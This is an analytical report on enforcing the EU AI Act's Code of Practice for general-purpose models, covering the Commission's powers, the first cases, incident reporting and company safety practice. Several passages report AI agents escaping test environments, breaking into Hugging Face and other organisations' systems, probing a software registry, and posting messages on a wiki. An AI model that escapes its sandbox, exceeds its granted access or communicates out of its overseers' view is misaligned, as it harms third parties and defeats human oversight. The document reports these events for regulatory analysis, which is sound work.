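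The critics are more convincing about the Code's contents than about the act of signing it. Article 55 requires model evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", and the practices of leading developers, most of which have signed the Code, are good evidence of what that is. If these developers all check whether a model is deliberately underperforming on its tests, a company that doesn't check will struggle to defend its evaluations, whether or not it signed the Code. Some of the Code's measures can therefore become close to compulsory without anyone voting on them.

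This argument doesn't apply to every measure, because the Act refers to the state of the art only for model evaluation. A company that refuses to sign the code can probably leave out extras such as the board committee if it manages the risks well in other ways. It would have much more trouble leaving out serious adversarial testing or protection for its model weights, because the Act itself requires both.

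## How the Code figures in enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of the Article 55 duties, the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to comply with its requests for information and for access to models, as Virkkunen had announced in remarks quoted by Agence Europe. The first cases concern AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that got into other organisations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the agents. Both companies have signed the Code, which plainly covers this kind of accident, though the Act may not cover it.

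### What the Commission can do

The AI Office uses these powers on the Commission's behalf.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting the AI Board |
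| Require changes (Article 93) | To enforce the duties on documentation and copyright, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or a failure to cooperate |

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply.

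Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but oddly omits Article 55. The Commission can fine a company for assessing its risks carelessly. But before it can make the company add a particular safeguard, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern, which takes time and skilled people.

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants help from specialised AI safety firms. The two teams' roughly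 70 people are not hopelessly few for the 5 to 15 companies that the Safety chapter's drafters had in mind, but any one of those companies can easily assign more people than that to a dispute.

### How supervision differs for signatories

Under the guidelines, the Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies should expect more requests for information. This is because signatories to the Safety chapter have already sent the AI Office their Frameworks and Model Reports. An official can look up how a signatory defines a dangerous loss of control, for example, but may first have to ask a company that has not signed whether it has a definition.

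Article 89 supports this approach by letting the AI Office monitor whether providers adhere to codes of practice, as part of monitoring compliance with the Act. A signatory therefore can't claim that its conduct under the Code is outside the Office's remit, although Article 89 doesn't make the Code binding.

In the first cases, both companies received a formal request even though they had signed the Code. Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

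These topics match the Code more closely than the Act. Both cover security. Article 55 does not mention external evaluation, and the Act refers to external testing elsewhere only as one option, in a recital and in an annex on documentation, while the Code's Safety chapter has detailed rules on it. The chapter also requires companies to monitor how people use a model after release, which Article 55 does not mention. The Commission therefore seems to be basing its questions on the Code. If it sent the same questions to companies that had refused to sign, they too now have to explain what they do on the topics the Code covers.

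### The first cases, from July to December 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Both companies told EU officials about the incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

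The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), announced the next day, listed loss of control and cyber offence among the risks providers must address, and noted that AI acting outside human control had recently drawn public attention. The announcement did not name either company. A few days earlier, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained to Soares that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in was "silence".

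News of the first information requests came out in late August. In September, the press reported further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and the Commission publicly warned companies to take incident reporting seriously.

On 9 October the Commission convened the Scientific Panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and models that help build better models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

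It is unclear whether these were the requests already in the news in August. Virkkunen's description suggests a general set of questions to all the leading developers. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the requests to the two companies in October and links them to the break-ins, so there may have been a second, more specific round.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Its sources said the Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation or found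 that either company broke the law.

The Commission was preparing a case four months after getting its powers, which is quick by its standards. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had campaigned for early action, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has reason to be careful, because both companies in the first AI cases are American. When it fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies.

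Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover risks to fundamental rights. Her concern is reasonable, since a biased model will rarely produce an event as dramatic as a break-in. But an agent that escapes a test and attacks third parties is still a good first case, because the harm is easy to describe, the companies admit the basic facts, and the Code names the risk.

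### Which incidents the companies reported

Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders know only what the Commission and the companies have disclosed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's reporting. The company reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it did not report an incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

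The sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. TNW reported that OpenAI had filed a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote the same and said that Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, had confirmed the filing on 7 September. Euractiv reported eleven days later that OpenAI had filed nothing on the wiki. All of this coverage seems to go back to the same remarks by Regnier, who said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Some listeners may have thought he meant the wiki when he was talking about the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's version is probably safer, because its reporter was checking with the Commission which incidents OpenAI had reported, but the question is open.

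Anthropic informed EU officials, but nobody has said publicly whether it filed a formal incident report or told them less formally.

The Hugging Face break-in is the easy case under the Code, because the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met that limit.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems case. Independent researchers reported on 11 September that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If the researchers' account gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach, the Code's reporting deadline was 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. If the agents tried to exploit the flaw and failed, it was a near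 miss, which OpenAI did not have to report separately.

Hennis doubts that the wiki episode met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no serious damage to property is known. But he points out that the Code's list of methods for monitoring a released model includes watching public forums for unusual patterns of use, and agents filling an abandoned wiki with messages would be such a pattern. The Code offers this method only as an option, so OpenAI did not necessarily break a promise by missing the messages.

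Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly, since it reported only what seems to be its worst incident. This explanation fits the pattern, although outside researchers, not the company, revealed the RubyGems case. Because a report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing, OpenAI could report the Hugging Face break-in and still argue that the Act did not apply to it.

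### The argument that the Act does not cover testing

That argument starts from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and he finds it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. His comments appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report.

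Article 3 also supports his argument. As the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes, its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On that wording, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose model, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

The exclusion is sensible because a university or start-up would test fewer ideas if it had to comply with the whole Act first. Under Article 2(8), other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies to this testing.

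It could also be argued that punishing a company for an accident during safety testing is unfair, because the rules call for such tests. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and the Code asks companies to draw out everything a model can do. Herbosch and Bastians describe the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in as an internal cybersecurity evaluation, which is roughly the kind of test regulators want. A company punished for an accident during such a test might run gentler tests next time. But the Code also requires secure test environments, and the Commission could reasonably punish a company for failing to secure one without discouraging the tests themselves.

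### The argument that it does

An anonymous Commission official accepted part of Scannell's point, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

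The comparison is hard to find in the text of the Act. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and an escape doesn't do that. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The break-ins don't fit that definition because nobody intended these agents to break into other companies.

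Most of the Commission's better arguments depend on which models were involved. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If the other model was already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) does not cover tests of it, because the exclusion ends at release.

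The guidelines might cover the internal model too. They treat everything that a company develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, before and after release. If OpenAI built its research model on the same run as a model that Europeans could already use, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market and that the test was part of its lifecycle. OpenAI could object that this applies a rule meant to reduce paperwork too broadly. The argument would still be much more ordinary than the one about viruses, and the Commission published it a year before the incident. Public accounts do not show whether the two models shared a pre-training run, which may be why the AI Office wanted more documents.

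Another argument is that the Act covers even a purely internal model if it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights, as the law firm Weil explains. Andrš warns companies not to assume that anything kept in-house is out of scope. An unreleased model might count as essential if a lab relies on it to build the models it sells. A model that breaks into a company's systems and reaches its customers' data might affect those customers' rights, although the lab would answer that the rule concerns what it uses the model for, and that it was not using the model to break into companies.

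Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, analyzed this problem before any of the incidents. He found four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering internal use and tested each against the exceptions, including one for models developed solely for scientific research. His employer, Apollo Research, also discusses a narrower reading of Article 2(8) in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). On that reading, the exclusion covers only the time before any deployment, inside or outside the company, so a model that staff already use for their daily work has left the research phase, while one that exists only inside an experiment is still in it.

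Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That fits Article 55's reference to risks from a model's "development". But the easiest way to reconcile Article 55 with Article 2(8) is to require a provider to account for those risks only once it releases the model. On that reading, the Commission's case would depend on what the companies did after the incidents.

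On balance, Scannell's reading is stronger for a model that shares nothing with any released model and that the company uses only for experiments. The Commission's reading is stronger if the model was on the market or came from the same pre-training run as one that was. These cases may therefore depend less on whether the Act covers testing in general than on facts about training runs that only the companies and the AI Office know.

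### Whether the Commission can enforce the Code's promises about testing

The Code doesn't have this problem of scope. Its signatories promise to assess risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, and the Code lists isolated environments for running models among its defences. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's test environment was weak, the company probably broke its commitments under the Code, whether or not it also broke the law.

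But the Commission cannot fine a company for that alone, because a voluntary text cannot widen the scope of a regulation. In April, Regnier cited Anthropic's signature in connection with unreleased models. If he meant that the company had a legal duty, that duty would have to come from the Act.

The promise can still matter indirectly. Suppose that on 1 October 2027, six weeks before its release, Larch escapes from a test and enters a Dutch university's servers. The company reports nothing and releases the model on 16 November. If Article 2(8) covers the escape, the company owes no fine for it. But Article 55 applies in full once Larch is on the market. The company then has to show that it has assessed the risk of losing control of the model, and it can't do that convincingly if it ignores the escape, which is the best evidence it has. A Model Report that left out the escape would break the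 Code and be strong evidence of a breach of the Act.

The AI Office could also ask about the escape once Larch was on sale, since the answer would help it judge the released model. If the company refused to reply, claiming that the escape was exempt, or gave a misleading answer, it would risk a fine. Information requests are therefore useful to the Commission even for conduct that it may have no power to punish.

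Before requiring a measure under Article 93, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic could offer to let outsiders inspect their test environments, which would go further than the Code. A company might well prefer that to years of litigation over the exemption in Article 2(8), and the Commission would get safer laboratories without having to win that dispute. But no court would then decide what the exemption means, so the next company could raise it again.

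Timing is another reason to expect a settlement. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. EU law does not normally allow a heavier penalty than the one in force when the conduct took place. The Commission would therefore probably need to base a fine on something that continued or happened after 2 August, such as a test environment the company failed to repair, a report it still had not filed, or a false answer to the AI Office.

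## Whether company practice matches the Code

Leading AI companies were writing safety policies well before the Code required them. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code's Framework as similar to these policies. In a talk published as *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker called Model Reports "basically system cards", the documents many companies release with a new model.

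Studies of companies' published policies suggest that a company could meet some of the Safety chapter's testing rules by sending the AI Office documents it already has, but that these would leave large gaps on acceptable risk, unfamiliar dangers and internal oversight.

### Practice before the Code took effect

In April 2025, while the experts were finishing the Code, Lily Stelling and colleagues published *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. They searched the public policies and model documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure under the third draft's 16 safety commitments. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies. They cautioned that a match did not indicate legal compliance, and they took no position on whether the measures were good.

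This is strong evidence against the claim that the draft was unworkable, because a measure is unlikely to be impossible if five competitors have described something like it. It is much weaker evidence that the Code recorded normal practice, because five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, the five could differ from one measure to the next, and a relevant passage may promise less than the measure requires.

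A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the promises in the 12 published policies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. A vague promise ("we may consider") scored lower than a firm one. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

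They also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%, far more than any real company. So the earlier study could find precedents for most measures even though no company came close to adopting them all.

Companies scored lowest on matters that the Safety chapter treats as central. The chapter requires companies to search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, but no company scored above 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none published the probability and severity of the harms in its scenarios. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

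On all these points, the Code went further than what most companies had promised in public, though the reason probably differs from point to point. Companies could have copied audit committees from banking years ago, but anyone would find it hard to produce a defensible estimate of the probability of a biological attack.

The percentages are an imperfect measure of how well companies follow the Code. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. They note that the criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but they did not design them to match the Code. They scored what companies had written, so a company could score well by defining a threshold that was far too high, or score badly because it had not disclosed good practices. Their employer, SaferAI, had also helped write the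 policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

Signing the Code is only weakly related to a company's score. Seven of the 12 companies have signed the Safety chapter, and their median score is 18%. The median for the other five is 16%, a difference too small to mean much in such a small group.

### Grades since the Code took effect

In December 2025, four months after the duties began to apply, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found companies' safety practices "below the bar set by emerging standards", and named the Code as one of those standards. Its reviewers said companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards.

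For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The Institute showed the experts which parts of the Code were relevant to each indicator, but only as background, and the experts applied their own standards. No published study seems to have graded companies against each measure in the final Code.

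The table combines the two sets of results for five companies that signed the Safety chapter and one, Meta, that did not.

| Company | Signed the Safety chapter | Policy score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Policy grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C+ |
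| Google | Yes | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | D- |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No published policy | F | F |
| Meta | No | 21% | C- | D+ |

Meta scores higher than two signatories in every column, and in 2025 it narrowly outscored Google too. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google relied more on discretionary wording. The experts who graded the companies in 2026 looked at more kinds of evidence and placed Google higher than Meta.

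Mistral promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety policy but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues compiled their results. It then signed the whole Code, which lets a company keep the full text of its Framework confidential. Mistral could therefore deserve its F for what the public can see even if it has given the AI Office an excellent Framework. It may also have no model that requires a Framework.

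### Six companies on four of the Code's requirements

Stelling and colleagues found that only Google covered all four areas on their own list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research. The last is only part of loss of control, one of the Code's compulsory risks, but Google's policy also covered models that might use reasoning to get around human oversight. Most companies covered two to four areas and gave little reason for leaving out the rest. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has since added provisions on loss of control.

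Cohere, a smaller signatory, explained that it excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating models from its analysis because it considered the research on them methodologically immature. This is scientifically respectable, but the Safety chapter would require the analysis for a model in the top tier.

The Code requires measurable risk tiers. The experts told Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and told OpenAI, Google and Meta to make theirs measurable. On this requirement, the three leading signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) are hardly ahead of Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

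xAI moved backwards. Its draft policy contained specific thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025, a few weeks after it had announced that it would sign the Safety chapter. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have given the AI Office better tiers in private. In public, the experts found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

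**Outside evaluation.** The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google's outside testers choose their own methods, and Google does not keep their prompts unless they agree to share them. This arrangement is close to what the Code requires. But Google's staff, not the testers, then rate how severe the results are and write the reports.

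xAI told the Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned outside tests, but in 2026 it did not answer the survey for the first time. Meta, which has no duty under the Code to admit outsiders, did answer. It also pays people who find flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. The experts recommended that it let auditors check whether it follows its own policy.

A company's policy shows little about how it handles incidents until one happens, so most of the evidence comes from incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not the RubyGems case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found its own cases. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed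 a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for a Claude model to review. The company found no other case as serious, and it notified everyone affected.

The search was thorough, but the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic would not necessarily have missed a deadline, because the Code's reporting periods begin only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to show them to an outside evaluator, which also illustrates the value of such evaluators.

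### What outsiders could verify at Anthropic

Model Reports are confidential, so nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can compare them with the Code. The closest public substitute is a series of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, covers the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover cyberattacks or manipulation of the public, which the Code requires companies to assess, though Anthropic may assess them elsewhere.

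METR has reviewed parts of these reports several times. Three of its staff assessed the argument about misalignment on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved some of its methodology but did not change its conclusions.

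Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they called the evidence about alignment and safeguards "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

The difference matters because the Code requires a company to justify accepting a risk and to leave a safety margin for improvements in the model. An argument based on what a model can't do gets weaker with every release. If Anthropic made the same argument in a Model Report, the AI Office could reasonably ask what would replace it once it no longer holds.

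The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they couldn't check that the tests had gone as the company described. Readers of the public version could verify even less. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from that version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the redactions, but they also made the company look better.

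In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

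Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, as the Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported.

METR published the first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Vague tiers make such disputes more likely. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so readers can't easily compare the two reports.

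The public could see much less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. Its greater access gave it a better basis for its judgement, but the redactions made that judgement harder for anyone else to check. Readers now have to trust METR more and Anthropic less, which is progress, but it depends on Anthropic's goodwill towards METR.

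Outsiders know even less about security. The Future of Life Institute did not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. There is some reason to worry, because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary promises in which companies had the worst record on securing model weights and the best on measures such as watermarking. The public record doesn't show whether Commitment 6, which covers security, is the part of the Safety chapter that has changed company practice most or the part that companies neglect most.

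### Whether the Code changed anything

Companies announced many of their safety policies at about the time the experts were writing the Code. More than half of the 12 policies that existed by late 2025 were announced that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. But sixteen companies had promised to write such policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the AI Office had recruited participants for the drafting. California now requires the largest developers to publish their policies and can fine developers that break them. A company that improved its policy in late 2025 therefore had at least three reasons to do so: the Code, its promise at Seoul and California's law.

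Some improvements clearly had origins other than the Code. Anthropic published its first externally reviewed risk report in October 2025, when the Code was new, but *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own policy. The Code's drafters had also borrowed heavily from company policies, so where the two are similar, either could have influenced the other.

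One possible test of the Code's effect is to compare signatories with Meta, which did not sign, and the result is unfavorable to the Code. Between the Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, and Anthropic's and Google's grades did not change.

The comparison is limited evidence against the Code, because the Code may have influenced Meta even though Meta didn't sign it. Meta has the same legal duties as other companies for its new models, and the Commission encourages companies that decline to sign the Code to compare their own measures with it. All the evidence behind those grades also predates the Commission's power to impose fines.

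More troubling, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Measure 4.2 of the Code bars a company from going ahead with a model that poses an unacceptable risk, with no exception for what competitors do. The three signatories may have kept to that rule in the confidential Frameworks they gave the AI Office, which would make those promises stricter than their current public ones.

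A company can have two sets of safety commitments. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because they considered it more comprehensive. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called the new document a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the criticism and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the document as necessary for flexibility. If Anthropic also relies on the framework for the Code, Calvin's objection is serious, because Measure 4.2 covers a company's own use of a model. His objection also suggests that regulation may lead a company to write down the minimum for the regulator and feel freer to revise its other commitments.

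The best evidence that the Code has changed practice would be signatories adopting, after July 2025, a measure that the Code requires and other rules do not. Coverage of harmful manipulation nearly fits this description. Few companies covered it in 2025, and California's law does not list it among the catastrophic risks that developers must address. Google added it to its policy in September 2025, two months after the experts delivered the Code. However, Google may have planned the change anyway, and one company's policy is weak evidence of the Code's effect.

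Researchers can't look for many more such cases because they have too little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their own policies, and no standardised audits. The AI Office is much better placed because it should have the signatories' full Frameworks and a dated record of every change. It could publish how many companies have added a risk, a numerical tier or a chief risk officer since signing, without naming them.

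## Revising the Code, and the case for putting its rules in the law

The experts who wrote the Safety chapter expected it to need updating. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, they asked the Commission to review the text about every two years, allow emergency updates in very rare cases, and publish guidance in between. By early December 2026 the wording had not changed since 10 July 2025, though companies and officials were interpreting it slightly differently.

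### A formal revision needs new signatures

Article 56(8) of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", but sets no timetable. The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. The Commission's published answers on the Code, last updated in July 2026, still describe that review as a future step. Uuk's account of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November mentions a stocktaking of new technology but no review of the Code.

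Repeating the original process would be slow because it involved 40 workshops and more than 1,600 written submissions. The Commission says it may propose a streamlined version, and the people who wrote the chapter agreed that a review need not be as thorough.

Getting companies to accept a revised Code is a bigger problem than the time a revision takes. The revised Code applies only to companies that sign it, so making it stricter could lose signatories, while loosening it probably would not. The Commission has not explained what happens to a company that prefers the old version. The Commission could presumably find that the old text no longer covers the Act's duties, and following it would then do little to show compliance. An emergency update would face the same problem unless signatories had agreed in advance to accept it.

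There is plenty to revise. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare. It also found that evaluations focus mostly on a model's standard release and less consistently cover trusted access programmes, which open a model's riskier abilities to vetted users. In the invented example, Larch's company relied on such a programme for questions about pathogens. If it tested only what ordinary customers could get, it wouldn't know how much a dishonest researcher could learn through the programme.

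### What the Signatory Taskforce can change

Changing the Code's text would take a formal update, but signatories and the AI Office can use the Signatory Taskforce to influence how companies interpret it. That influence is considerable because the Code relies so heavily on the word "appropriate". According to the European Commission, a document called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members.

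The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, is an example. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained how data on the use of a released model can help a company monitor its risks, which is ordinary technical help. But participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor is releasing something potentially unsafe. The Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

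That sounds strict, but Measure 4.2 bars a company from going ahead with unacceptable risks and makes no exception for what competitors do. The Office may have been trying to limit clauses that some companies had already written into their policies. A company could also argue that its risk is acceptable because its model adds little danger when a more dangerous one is already on sale. Still, an official who says an exception is for rare cases has more or less accepted that it exists. If the Office now reads the measure this way, it relaxed one of the Code's firmest rules in a meeting with the Code's signatories.

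### Guidance, and a standard that moves by itself

Under the chapter's recitals, signatories are to interpret it "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". This gives guidance unusual weight, because signatories have already agreed to read the current Code in line with guidance that the Office has yet to write, whereas a revised Code would apply to them only if they agreed to it. A signatory that objects to new guidance can withdraw from the Code.

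Besides the July 2025 guidelines and the template for incident reports, the Commission has published some narrower texts. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent. Its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility within a company for risks, interprets the Code much as a lawyer would interpret a statute. The report considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, and the EU principle that a rule should have a practical effect. It also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

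It is doubtful whether a workshop report or a legal analysis counts as "guidance" in the recital's sense, because neither need represent the AI Office's own position. A signatory that ignored the checklist for Commitment 8 would probably not break any promise, but it might have to explain to the Office why it had ignored a report the Commission published.

The chapter can also become stricter without being revised, because signatories must keep both their Frameworks and their model testing at least "state-of-the-art". If researchers found a reliable way in 2029 to catch models that deliberately underperform on tests, Larch's company would have to use that method, or an equally good one, on its next model.

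Industry practice has changed since July 2025. By October 2026, for example, Anthropic was giving METR's staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team had. That could be the new state of the art for outside evaluation, or Anthropic may be voluntarily doing more than the Code requires. The AI Office does not seem to have said which, and no court has ruled on what "state of the art" means.

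*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, since companies still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Office could probably publish one as guidance, and signatories would not have to sign anything new.

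### How a harmonised standard would replace the Code

Under the Act, the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. A standard covering only cybersecurity would presumably leave the Code in use for everything else.

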